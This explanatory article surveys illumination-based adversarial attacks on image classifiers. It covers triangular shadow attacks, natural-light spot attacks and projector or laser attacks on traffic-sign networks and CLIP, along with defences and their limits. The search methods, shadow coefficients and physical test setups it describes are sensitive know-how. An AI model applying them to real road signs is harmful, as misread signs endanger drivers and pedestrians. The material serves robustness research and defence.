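# Shadow, Natural-Light and Relighting Attacks on Image Classifiers, and How They Compare as Robustness Tests

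## Image classifiers, lighting and adversarial examples

An illumination attack searches for a change in light or shadow that makes an image classifier mislabel an image. An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Researchers use these attacks mainly to test robustness, by measuring how far a classifier's accuracy falls when the light changes and the object does not. Cameras on cars, phones and buildings record scenes with shadows, glare and dusk every day, and people rarely misidentify an object because the light has changed. Some of the attacks darken a patch of the picture, some brighten a spot, and others relight the whole scene.

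### How a classifier labels a picture

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns this list into one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, giving numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the label with the largest one. Many writers call that largest number the model's confidence, but softmax does not guarantee that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

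CLIP, a model from OpenAI, does not have the fixed set of labels that a conventional classifier learns from pictures sorted by hand. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be read as a direction in a space of many dimensions. A second network, the text encoder, does the same for text, in the same space. Training made each picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other pictures' captions.

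To classify with CLIP, the user writes one sentence per label, usually in the form "A photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds each sentence, and the image encoder embeds the picture. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each sentence's embedding, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program multiplies each similarity by a scale factor to get a logit, then applies softmax to the logits. Radford and colleagues let the model learn the scale factor but capped it at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the CLIP logit as 100 times the cosine similarity.

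Take a picture of a dog and three labels, with invented similarities:

| Label | Cosine similarity | Logit | Probability | Similarity in new light | Probability in new light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 27 | 84% | 0.25 | 24% |
| cat | 0.25 | 25 | 11% | 0.26 | 67% |
| fox | 0.24 | 24 | 4% | 0.24 | 9% |

The new light moved two similarities by only 0.02 and 0.01, but the factor of 100 made those shifts large enough to change the answer from a fairly confident "dog" to "cat". If the only labels were "dog" and "fox", the same relit picture would still be classified as a dog, at 73%, and the attack would have failed. So a result against a CLIP-style classifier depends on the set of labels and their wording, as well as on the model. Radford and colleagues found that the "A photo of a" template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names on ImageNet, a standard collection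 of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the bare names are ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

People call this use of CLIP zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the specific task. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. It was notably weak on German traffic signs. Research on physical attacks often targets road signs, and it is easy to make a weak classifier err.

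### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. They posed finding one as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is the smallest change r to an image x that makes the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label while every pixel value stays within its legal range. They found such images for every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

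Their experiments on handwritten digits compared adversarial changes with random noise. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a simple linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. The direction of a change can therefore matter far more than its size, and random sampling is a poor way to find the harmful directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial changes as "small but intentionally worst-case".

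"Small" needs a measure. Most of the literature uses one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner set out for an original image x and an altered image x′:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed: ‖x − x′‖₀ = the number of positions i where xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ. It ignores how much each one changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖x − x′‖₂ = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²). It can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
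- L-infinity is the largest single change: ‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. Every pixel may change, as long as none changes by more than the limit.

A norm-bounded attack sets a limit in one of these measures and searches only among images within it. Attacks can succeed even when the limit is tiny. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) reports, citing earlier work by Mao and colleagues, that an L-infinity change of at most 1/255, one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, can also change CLIP's prediction.

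The norms serve as proxies for human perception, but Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches it perfectly. A shadow across a road sign, for example, changes thousands of pixels by far more than norm-bounded attacks normally allow, yet a driver still reads the sign the same way. Most illumination attacks are therefore unrestricted, meaning that they allow large, visible changes as long as the image keeps its meaning.

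Definitions differ on how much an unrestricted attack must preserve. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, even an unnatural-looking one, as long as every human judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird or plainly showed a bicycle. The attacker won if the model confidently gave the other answer. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. People must still give the altered image its original label, the model must misclassify it after classifying the original correctly, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks must stay within a set tolerance of their rating for real images.

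It is hard to make attack images that people accept as unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues showed 346 participants images from six unrestricted attacks, and images from all six failed to pass as unmodified. Three of the attacks shift colours, and three use diffusion models (image generators that build a picture by removing noise step by step). None was a shadow or relighting attack, so the result does not directly apply to those. Still, it gives reason to distrust claims that an attack looks natural when they rest on a formula or on the researchers' own judgement. A shadow may not need to be invisible, though, since an observer can notice it without finding it suspicious.

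Requiring the model to have classified the original image correctly also matters when measuring an attack's success rate, which is the share of images the attack causes to be misclassified. Counting images the model already got wrong would inflate the rate with errors the attack didn't cause.

### What the attacker can see

Every attack has a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. The most generous assumption about knowledge is white-box access, where the attacker has the model itself. For a CLIP-style classifier, that includes the image encoder, the text embeddings of the labels, the logits and the gradients (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*). A gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, that shows how much the error would change if that value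 rose slightly. The attacker can use it to alter all the pixels at once in a direction that increases the error.

An attacker with score-based black-box access can submit images, called queries, and receive the model's confidence scores, but cannot see its weights or gradients. Decision-based access returns only the top label. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, note that attacks that use scores usually need fewer queries and succeed more often than attacks without them.

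A score-based attacker tries to reduce some quantity, commonly the gap between the two highest probabilities. For the dog above, that gap is 84% minus 11%, or 73 points. When it reaches zero, the label is about to flip. Javeri and colleagues describe two ways of shrinking the gap. The first is to estimate the gradient. The attacker nudges the image in m random directions, records how the gap changes each time, and averages the directions weighted by those changes, so a single estimate takes m + 1 queries. The second is random search, a gradient-free method. The attacker proposes a change, queries the model, keeps the change only if the gap has shrunk, and repeats. Some gradient-free methods keep a population of candidates and generate new ones from the best.

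Gradient-free search suits lighting particularly well because a shadow or a lamp has only a handful of settings, such as position, size and strength, while unrestricted pixel noise has over a hundred thousand. With so few settings, a search can make progress in a modest number of queries. Gradient-free search also works with real light. An attacker cannot compute gradients through a physical projector, but can photograph the lit object and have the model score the photograph.

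When a black-box search finds no adversarial example, the model may be robust, or the search may have run out of queries or gone in the wrong direction. This uncertainty affects every success rate in the field, and it makes a failed search weaker evidence of robustness than a successful one is of vulnerability. Javeri and colleagues use this weakness in a defence that keeps the winning label but alters the other information in the scores, so that a random search accepts bad steps and rejects good ones.

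### Light, surfaces and the LAB colour space

Why should a change of light leave the meaning of a picture alone? The usual answer starts from a model of how images form, which Corbi, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Albedo Estimation via Latent Bridge Matching*, trace to Barrow and Tenenbaum. The value of each pixel is the product of two things:

I(x, y) = A(x, y) · S(x, y)

Here A is reflectance (also called albedo), the share of light the surface reflects, and S is shading, the light that reaches the surface given its shape and surroundings. An idealised illumination attack changes S but not A, so the paint on the sign and the coat of the dog stay the same.

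Reflectance and lighting are hard to separate in an image. A pixel of value 0.4 may show a pale surface of reflectance 0.8 in half light or a darker one of reflectance 0.4 in full light, and infinitely many other pairs also fit. To get ground truth for one well-known test set, researchers had to spray-paint the objects grey and photograph them again. Retinex, an early algorithm by Land and McCann, handled the ambiguity by assuming that reflectance changes at sharp edges while shading varies smoothly, as *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) summarises. A hard-edged shadow violates this assumption because it creates a sharp edge in the shading. Classifiers may fail on such edges for a similar reason, but this is only a plausible guess.

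The product formula holds only for matte surfaces. It fails for shiny highlights, translucent materials and light that bounces between objects. An attack that simulates new light by multiplying pixel values therefore only approximates the real effect, and does so poorly for wet roads or polished metal.

Many programs adjust brightness in the LAB colour space instead of working on red, green and blue. LAB describes a colour by three numbers: L for lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a for the balance of green and red, and b for the balance of blue and yellow. An attack can thus darken a region by lowering L and leaving a and b alone. L follows the eye, which does not respond to light in proportion. The definition in the vocabulary of the International Commission on Illumination, CIE (2020), is, for all but very dark colours,

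L = 116 × (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16

where Y is the luminance of the colour and Yn that of a reference white. Half the light of white gives an L of about 76, not 50. To bring white down to 50, one must remove about 82% of the light. Halving L again, from 50 to 25, removes about 76% of what remains. Multiplying L by one constant across a region is therefore not quite the same as dimming the lamp by one constant, and real dimming would also pull a and b towards grey. The shadow attack uses this kind of shortcut, and the gap between it and real shade is one reason to test with a camera.

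### Early history: projectors and lasers, 2018 to 2022

The first light-based attacks added light with a device. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, used an office projector to cast a dark square with a single bright pixel onto a printed picture of a horse. Differential evolution, a population-based gradient-free method, chose the pixel's position and colour. A camera photographed each attempt, and a small ten-class classifier labelled the photo. The probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. When a toy car replaced the print, the probability of "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" became the top prediction.

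Their follow-up with ten figurines is more instructive because it had controls. Four of the classes did not react to the light at all. For the toy airplane, plain white light from the projector cut the average probability of the right label from 100% to 15%. A pixel at a random position cut it to 11%, and the evolved pattern cut it to 13%, so the search added almost nothing, at least for that object. Nichols and Jasper also noted that projectors can only add light, so no pattern can make a dark surface darker.

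Other groups worked on faces in the same years. *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022) lists attacks on face recognition that used infrared light in 2018, a beam of visible light in 2019 and real-time projection in 2020. In 2021, Duan, Mao and colleagues presented the adversarial laser beam, an attack that adjusts the physical parameters of a beam rather than individual pixels. All of these attacks need a device aimed at the target, and a coloured beam on a road sign looks odd. The next step was to use light that nobody would question. A paper on shadows, which *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists among the work at that year's main computer vision conference, called its method an attack "by natural phenomenon". Attacks with patches of ordinary light followed the same idea.

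## The shadow attack: darkening part of an object

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used an ordinary shadow instead of a laser or projector. They argue that a shadow, unlike a sticker, does not require the attacker to reach the sign. Their attack darkens one triangle on the sign and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It needs only score-based black-box access. They built and tested it on two small road-sign classifiers, and another group ran it on CLIP in 2025.

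### How the program draws a shadow

The program starts from a picture and a mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to the sign. The attacker supplies three corner points and a shadow coefficient k. The program draws the triangle, keeps only the part that overlaps the mask, converts the picture to LAB and multiplies L by k at those pixels. Then it converts the picture back to red, green and blue. For a pixel at position (i, j):

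(L, a, b) becomes (k·L, a, b) if (i, j) is inside both the triangle and the mask, and stays (L, a, b) otherwise.

With k fixed, the attacker chooses only six numbers, the coordinates of the three corners. The mask keeps the shadow off the background, although a real shadow would often darken the wall or the trees behind the sign too.

Zhong and colleagues measured the usual value of k, 0.43, on 400 photographs from SBU, a dataset in which shadows are marked. It is the average ratio of L inside the shadows to L outside them. The corresponding ratios were 0.99 for a and 0.90 for b, with standard deviations of only 0.05 and 0.07. Shadows changed lightness much more than colour, so the simulation leaves a and b unchanged. Zhong and colleagues also tried the YUV and HSL colour spaces, but LAB fit best.

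Under the CIE formula, a coefficient of 0.43 lowers a white surface's L from 100 to 43, which removes about 87% of the light. The 0.43 is an average, since k varies with the light source, the material and the camera, so Zhong and colleagues repeated their tests with values from 0.20 to 0.70. Before attacking a real sign, they cast a trial shadow on it and measured k.

The colour shift may be larger than the ratios suggest. Image software often stores a and b with 128 added, so neutral grey has a value of 128. If the SBU measurements used that scale, a ratio of 0.90 would take a neutral b from 128 to about 115, a visible shift towards blue. Real outdoor shade does look bluish, because the sky still lights it when the sun does not, but the simulated shadow lacks this tint.

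### Searching for the triangle

The search looks for the corners that make the classifier least confident in the right answer. Write V for the three corners, S(x, V, k) for the picture x with the shadow drawn on it, and f_true for the model's confidence in the true label. The attack then solves

minimise f_true(S(x, V, k)) over V, until the top label is no longer the true one.

A 32-by-32-pixel image, the usual size in this line of research, has about 178 million possible sets of three corners for the shadow, so trying them all is impractical. Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from queries, but the estimates kept exploding or vanishing. They suspect this happened because corner coordinates must be whole numbers of pixels and each pixel is either in the shadow or out of it, so moving a corner slightly often changes nothing.

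They turned to particle swarm optimisation, a gradient-free method that its inventors modelled on flocks of birds looking for food. Each particle is one candidate triangle, a point z in a space of six dimensions, and it has a velocity v. In the standard form of the method, every round updates each particle like this:

v ← w·v + c₁r₁·(p − z) + c₂r₂·(g − z), and then z ← z + v

Here p is the best triangle this particle has found so far, g is the best that any particle has found, r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and w, c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each particle keeps some of its old direction while moving towards its own best triangle and the swarm's. Scoring one triangle on one picture takes one query. The search stops at the first misclassification or after the last round.

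A swarm can settle in a poor region, so a failed search restarts from new random positions, for up to five runs. More runs helped only slightly. The success rate was 98.50% on the American signs described below and 91.76% on the German ones with 10 runs, and 99.18% and 93.22% with 100. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, dispute the use of swarm search and prefer estimated gradients for their own attack with light.

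### Results on traffic signs

The tests used two collections of sign photographs. LISA holds American signs in 47 classes, of which Zhong and colleagues kept the 16 most common, and GTSRB holds German signs in 43 classes. Each has its own network, called LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, both taken from a 2018 study of stickers on signs by Eykholt and colleagues. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters over the picture to detect local patterns.)

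| k | Light removed from a white surface | LISA success | LISA mean queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97% | 100.00% | 26.6 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| 0.43 | 87% | 98.23% | 91.2 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
| 0.55 | 77% | 93.18% | 169.2 | 84.25% | 188.3 |
| 0.70 | 59% | 72.71% | 293.4 | 66.73% | 343.4 |

Success falls slowly as the shadow gets lighter. Even at k = 0.70, a pale shadow by the standards of SBU, the attack finds a suitable triangle for about seven signs in ten. At the dark end, successful attacks take an average of 27 queries, which gives the swarm little time to converge, so many different dark triangles probably fool LISA-CNN. The query averages exclude failed attacks, which used up all their rounds.

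These success rates count every test image, including any that the network would misclassify without the attack. Such images can add only a little to the rates, at most 0.37 points on LISA and 1 point on GTSRB, because the two networks classify 99.63% and 99.00% of clean images correctly.

A greater limitation is that the published rates describe only well-lit signs, because Zhong and colleagues removed every image in which the sign was already dark or in shade. They used a cut-off of 120 for the average L on the sign. L normally goes up to 100, so the cut-off must refer to the 0 to 255 scale that software often uses to store it, where 120 corresponds to about 47.

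Shapes with more edges work somewhat better than triangles. Using nine edges instead of three raised the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB. Zhong and colleagues kept the triangle because complicated outlines look unnatural, take longer to compute and are hard to produce with a real object. The triangle's scores here differ by about 0.3 points from those in the main test, which gives a rough idea of how much the random search varies from run to run.

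The two target networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, may be unusually easy to fool. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained both networks on both collections and compared them with general-purpose networks such as ResNet18 and MobileNetv2. Their attacks added computed patterns to the sign's surface, some resembling dirt and others conspicuous. LISA-CNN, which was the smallest model at about 739,000 parameters, was the easiest to fool, while MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both kinds of pattern. Size did not explain the difference, since GTSRB-CNN has over 16 million parameters and was still easier to fool than most of the general-purpose networks.

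The result from Pavlitska and colleagues is only indirect evidence about shadows, which they did not test. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested shadows and patches of light on both sign-specific and general networks. Networks with a spatial transformer were the most resistant. This component learns to shift, rotate and rescale the picture before the rest of the network classifies it.

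### Shadows in front of a camera

A triangle that works on one stored picture may fail when the camera moves closer or the exposure changes. For physical tests, Zhong and colleagues therefore scored each triangle on eleven versions of the picture, the original and ten random variations. The variations lowered the resolution, changed the brightness, tilted the viewpoint, added motion blur and shifted k a little. The search then minimised the average confidence in the true label:

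minimise E_t [ f_true(t(S(x, V, k))) ] over V

where t is a random variation and E_t the average over them. This technique, called Expectation Over Transformation, makes every candidate cost eleven queries instead of one.

The attack was also designed to produce a consistent error, because a car could take a majority vote over many video frames, and wrong labels that differ from frame to frame might lose to the right one. After a first search found a wrong label, a second search moved the triangle to make the classifier as confident as possible in that label.

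The outdoor test used an American speed limit 25 sign, with a piece of cardboard casting the shadow in sunlight. A camera moving towards the sign recorded 220 frames. LISA-CNN misclassified all of them, 95.91% as a speed limit of 35, so a majority vote across the frames would also have been wrong.

For the indoor tests, Zhong and colleagues used a flashlight in a dark stairwell and filmed 100 frames for each of four signs.

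| Sign | Frames misread | Most common wrong label | Share of frames with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 25 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 88% |
| Speed limit 30 | 100% | Speed limit 35 | 93% |
| Speed limit 35 | 95% | Speed limit 30 | 71% |
| Speed limit 45 | 100% | Signal ahead | 76% |

These tests show that the effect persists with a real camera and a real shadow, which the LAB formula alone could not show. But they include only five videos, and every sign is a speed limit sign. For the outdoor video, the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame. A car has to find the sign before classifying it, and a shadow might make the sign easier or harder to find.

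The sun's movement limits how long a shadow works, and Zhong and colleagues used this to design a variant they call a scheduled attack. They simulated a fixed piece of cardboard one metre in front of eight German speed-limit signs and computed the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35 in the morning. The classifier misread each sign around the planned time of 8:30, for between dozens of seconds and several minutes. It read one 30 sign as an 80 from 8:28:07 and as a 20 from 8:30:07, then read it correctly again after 8:30:52. They did not repeat this outdoors. A shadow tuned to one moment therefore works only briefly, but it may return on the next clear day.

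Zhong and colleagues admit two main limits. The attack needs one strong light source, because in weak light or under several lamps the shadow is too pale to have much effect. They also could not reliably make the classifier give a label chosen in advance, probably because a shadow can only darken one region, which leaves too few ways to change the prediction. The second search described above makes a wrong answer stable, but it does not let the attacker choose that answer.

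In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) measured how often one shadow fools a classifier during a car's whole approach to a sign. They used GTSRB, whose pictures come in sequences of 30 frames taken during such an approach. Within each sequence, they kept the shadow's shape and darkness fixed and let only its size grow. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates, chose the shape and a k between 0.3 and 0.9. The classifier was 97.3% accurate on clean test sequences.

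Triangular shadows succeeded on 40.4% of the sequences when success required the classifier to misclassify at least 29 of the 30 frames, and on 65.7% when it required at least 17. Adding a second goal to the search, disturbing a separate network's attention map (which shows the parts of a picture that network weighs most), raised these rates to 52.3% and 84.2%. Four-cornered shadows did a few percentage points better.

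The best strict result, 56.9%, is far below the 90.47% that Zhong and colleagues reported for single GTSRB images. Part of the gap must come from requiring one shadow for a whole sequence, but the two studies also differ in image size, shadow darkness and search method, so it is impossible to say how much. The sequences were altered only in software. The results do not conflict with the outdoor video, which showed one sign for which a lasting shadow exists.

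### Training against shadows

The obvious defence is to train the classifier on shadowed pictures. Full adversarial training would run the swarm search on every training image in every pass through the data, which Zhong and colleagues considered too slow. Instead, they added a shadow with random corners and a random k to each image, then attacked the retrained networks at k = 0.43.

Training on random shadows raised the attack's failure rate from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy dropped by less than 0.1 points. (The reported LISA success rate of 98.23% implies a failure rate of 1.77%, not 1.73%, so one of the two figures is slightly wrong.) Successful attacks also needed more queries, averaging 850 instead of 91 on LISA and 465 instead of 127 on GTSRB. But the search still found a triangular shadow that fooled the classifier for 59% of the LISA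 images and 74% of the GTSRB images, so the training helped with typical shadows but left the classifier vulnerable to many of the worst ones.

Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, gave the network an extra input that shadows barely affect. Besides the three colour channels, it receives a black-and-white threshold map. A pixel in the map is white if it is brighter than a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it, and black if not. Suppose a shadow multiplies every value in that block by the same factor. The pixel and the average then shrink together, and the comparison comes out as before:

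s > T exactly when k·s > k·T

where s is the pixel's value and T the local average. The map therefore changes mainly along the shadow's border, where the block is half in light. Wang and colleagues also tested an edge map, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. They expected it to depend more on the shadow's darkness, because a shadow weakens the edges inside it while the method's cut-offs apply to the whole image.

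Both versions also trained on random shadows and on tilted, rotated and shifted copies of the images. The table gives the results for GTSRB at k = 0.43.

| Defence | Attack fails on | Mean queries | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.53% | 127 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Random-shadow training | 25.57% | 465 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Threshold map | 76.63% | 355 | Wang and colleagues |
| Edge map | 78.02% | 456 | Wang and colleagues |

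When Wang and colleagues tested random-shadow training themselves, the attack failed on 28.38% of images, close to the original figure. The maps are therefore a large improvement, though they lower clean accuracy by roughly one point. As predicted, the threshold map's score varied less with darkness, rising from 73.82% at k = 0.20 to 78.57% at k = 0.70, while the edge map's rose from 75.41% to 85.46%. One of their claims is wrong because their comparison of query counts lists about 126 for random-shadow training, which is Zhong and colleagues' figure for the undefended network. The correct figure is 465, and neither map makes a successful attack need more queries than that.

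Wang and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. They reran the original attack code on the defended network. The swarm could adapt to the network's scores, which reflected the maps, but nobody redesigned the shadow to exploit the maps. An informed attacker might use more corners, or run the shadow's border through a digit so that the map shows a false stroke. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps cause gradient masking, meaning that they make gradients useless to an attacker without necessarily removing the network's errors. Masking alone cannot explain the result, since a swarm uses no gradients. But this particular search failed 78% of the time, and a better one could fail less often. Wang and colleagues call the method a starting point, insufficient for real sign recognition.

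### Newer networks and a defence based on language

The most recent test, from August 2026, is by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. They made shadow images that fool LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, then tested four newer networks on the same images. Two were ResNets, which are convolutional, and two were transformers, which compare patches from across the picture. On GTSRB, accuracy fell from 96–99.5% on clean images to 57–71% on shadow images. On LISA, it fell from about 99% to 58–62%.

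These networks were much more accurate than GTSRB-CNN, which scored 9.53% in the original tests, but the attack was also much weaker. The search chose triangles that fooled an older network and never queried the newer ones. Searching against the newer networks directly would probably lower their accuracy further. Their losses of 28 to 40 points show that the weakness is not limited to the two older networks, but they don't establish how much more robust the newer ones are.

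Their defence does not train on shadowed images. A language model that accepts images writes a sentence about each sign, covering details such as its shape, colours and symbols, and a CLIP-style text encoder turns these descriptions and the class names into embeddings. During training, an extra loss term pulls the network's image features towards the description of the correct sign. A second term uses the similarity between class names so that the network learns which signs have related meanings. Once trained, the classifier runs without the text or the encoder.

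Accuracy on the shadow images rose by 3.3 to 12.5 points on GTSRB and by 4.5 to 10.2 points on LISA. The wording of the sign descriptions seems to matter, because one network scored 12.5 points higher under shadow than with ordinary training when the researchers used those descriptions, but 6.4 points lower when they used irrelevant text. None of the nine other defences they tried, which included blurring, JPEG compression and added noise, helped in every setting, and many made shadows more harmful. They leave tests against attackers with direct access to the defended network for future work, and their only physical test used printed patches.

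### Street View and the use of old photographs

Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, applied the attack to Google Street View photographs instead of prepared collections. The original attack needs a mask for each sign, and in street photographs the sign's outline changes with the camera angle. The new version makes the mask automatically by detecting edges, closing the gaps between them and keeping the largest closed outline. The swarm then searches within that mask.

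LISA-CNN misclassified all five signs tested, with 78% to 94% confidence in the wrong labels. It labelled a stop sign as a pedestrian crossing and a yield sign as "turn right". The shadows were digital, so the test shows the attack works on ordinary street photographs but provides no new evidence about real shadows. Training on random shadows corrected only two of the five errors, the stop and yield signs, which fits the modest gains Zhong and colleagues had found.

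Etim and Szefer proposed that a car look up three older Street View photographs of the same sign, classify them along with the current view, and take a majority vote. This corrected all five errors, a result the design almost guaranteed because LISA-CNN classified all 15 old photographs correctly and three right answers always outvote one wrong one. The defence relies on the attacker not being able to alter the archive or the car's estimate of its position. It cannot help with a new sign or in a country without Street View coverage, and if a road's speed limit has changed since the last photographs, the vote will favour the old limit.

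## The natural light attack: brightening a spot

Hsiao and colleagues reversed the shadow attack by brightening only one round spot on a road sign. The spot imitates everyday light, such as sun reflected from a building, a car's headlights or a flashlight. The attack needs only score-based black-box access. They first tested it on classifiers for LISA and GTSRB, the sign datasets used in the shadow tests, and another group later ran it on CLIP.

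Three numbers define the spot: the coordinates m and n of its centre, and its radius r. From these the program draws a mask M, with the value 1 at every pixel inside the circle and 0 elsewhere. A neural network called the generator, G, takes the picture x and the mask and predicts how much each pixel value should change:

x_lit = x + G(x, M)

### Why the attack uses a trained generator

The shadow formula can also brighten an area if the coefficient k is set above 1 instead of below it. Hsiao and colleagues tried this and compared the result with a photograph of a lit sign. The formula did not reproduce two effects of the light in the photograph, a change in the saturation (vividness) of the red areas and reflections on the black areas.

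Both failures follow from the formula, which multiplies L and leaves a and b unchanged, so it cannot change the colour the way strong light does. It also barely brightens black: a pixel with an L of 2 rises only to 3 when k is 1.5, while a glossy black surface can reflect a lamp brightly. Hsiao and colleagues add that two surfaces that look alike can respond differently to the same light because their textures differ. They took the idea of modelling each object's response from OPAD, a 2021 projector attack.

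The generator learns from pairs of pictures, one plain and one lit. Training adjusts it to reduce the mean squared error between its output and the lit picture:

error = ‖x_lit − x̃‖² / (H × W)

where x̃ is the lit picture from the pair, and H and W are the height and width in pixels.

For the digital tests, Hsiao and colleagues made the lit pictures by editing images rather than photographing real light. They chose four pictures from each class of sign and adjusted the colour values of each, in LAB or in HLS (hue, lightness and saturation), until it looked naturally lit. They then applied the adjustment to circles of random size and position, 100 times. If that means 100 copies of each picture, the 43 German classes supplied 17,200 pairs. The digital generator therefore imitates edits that looked right to the researchers, not measured light, though this is more flexible than using one constant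 for every sign. It was trained only on traffic signs, so there is no reason to expect it to produce realistic light on a dog or a chair.

The physical tests used real light. The researchers filmed each scene with and without the light and compared the frames in LAB colour space. Pixels whose colour shifted by more than a set threshold counted as lit. Black lettering shifted too little to pass the threshold, so the researchers blurred the comparison to fill the gaps.

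They also tested whether the hand-edited pairs helped the generator learn to simulate real light. They first trained it on 8,000 pairs made from 20 digital signs, on 7,500 pairs filmed from five physical signs, or on both, and then fine-tuned it on 1,500 more physical pairs. The edited pairs improved the final simulation with ordinary pre-training but not with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. The filmed pairs helped with both methods. The edited pairs therefore share some features with real light but do not replace it.

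### Searching for the spot

The search looks for the spot that most increases the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the true label:

maximise −ln f_true(x + G(x, M)) over m, n and r

The loss rises whenever that confidence falls, so the aim is the same as in the shadow attack. The method is different. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates slopes from the model's outputs alone, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used it to attack classifiers pixel by pixel. The estimate, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) writes out, compares the loss a little to either side of the current value:

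slope along zᵢ ≈ [loss(z + h·eᵢ) − loss(z − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here z is the list of values under attack, eᵢ picks out one of them and h is the size of the change. Estimating every slope takes two queries per value. That would be 301,056 queries for a picture with 150,528 pixel values, so the original attack updates only small batches of values at a time. A spot of light has three settings, so it takes six queries.

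The search then runs as follows:

1. Start from a random spot.
2. Nudge each setting, query the model and estimate the slopes.
3. If the slopes are nearly zero, return to step 1 with a new random spot.
4. Otherwise, move the spot a fixed distance γ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and return to step 2.

Hsiao and colleagues repeat the whole process for several rounds to add randomness. With the radius held fixed, step 4 is

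m ← m + γ·δm / √(δm² + δn²), and n ← n + γ·δn / √(δm² + δn²)

where δm and δn are the two slopes. Suppose they are 0.3 and −0.4. The square root is then 0.5, and a γ of 5 pixels moves the centre by +3 and −4 pixels. At six queries a step, a budget of 120 queries pays for 20 steps, including any spent on starts that led nowhere.

### Estimated gradients or a swarm?

Zhong and colleagues had tried the same kind of gradient estimate for shadows but abandoned it because the values exploded or vanished. Hsiao and colleagues argue that estimated gradients have a mathematical basis that particle swarms lack. To show that the approach suits light, they moved a circle with a radius of 10 pixels across one photograph and recorded the loss at every position, which produced a map with slopes that a search could follow to higher loss.

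Part of the disagreement probably comes from the shapes. Moving a circle with a radius of 10 pixels by one pixel changes about 40 pixels along its border, half of them becoming lit and half unlit. Moving one corner of an equilateral triangle with 20-pixel sides by one pixel changes only about 10 to 17 pixels, in two slivers, and any part of a sliver that lies off the sign has no effect. With so few pixels changing, the estimated slope depends heavily on rounding. It is zero when a small move changes no pixels, and very large when a tiny move puts one pixel into shadow, because the jump in loss is then divided by a very small number.

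The update rule also keeps an exploding estimate from making the spot jump across the picture, because it uses only the direction of the slopes. The restart in step 3 handles slopes that vanish. The generator may also help if it gives the light a softer edge than the hard one the shadow formula draws.

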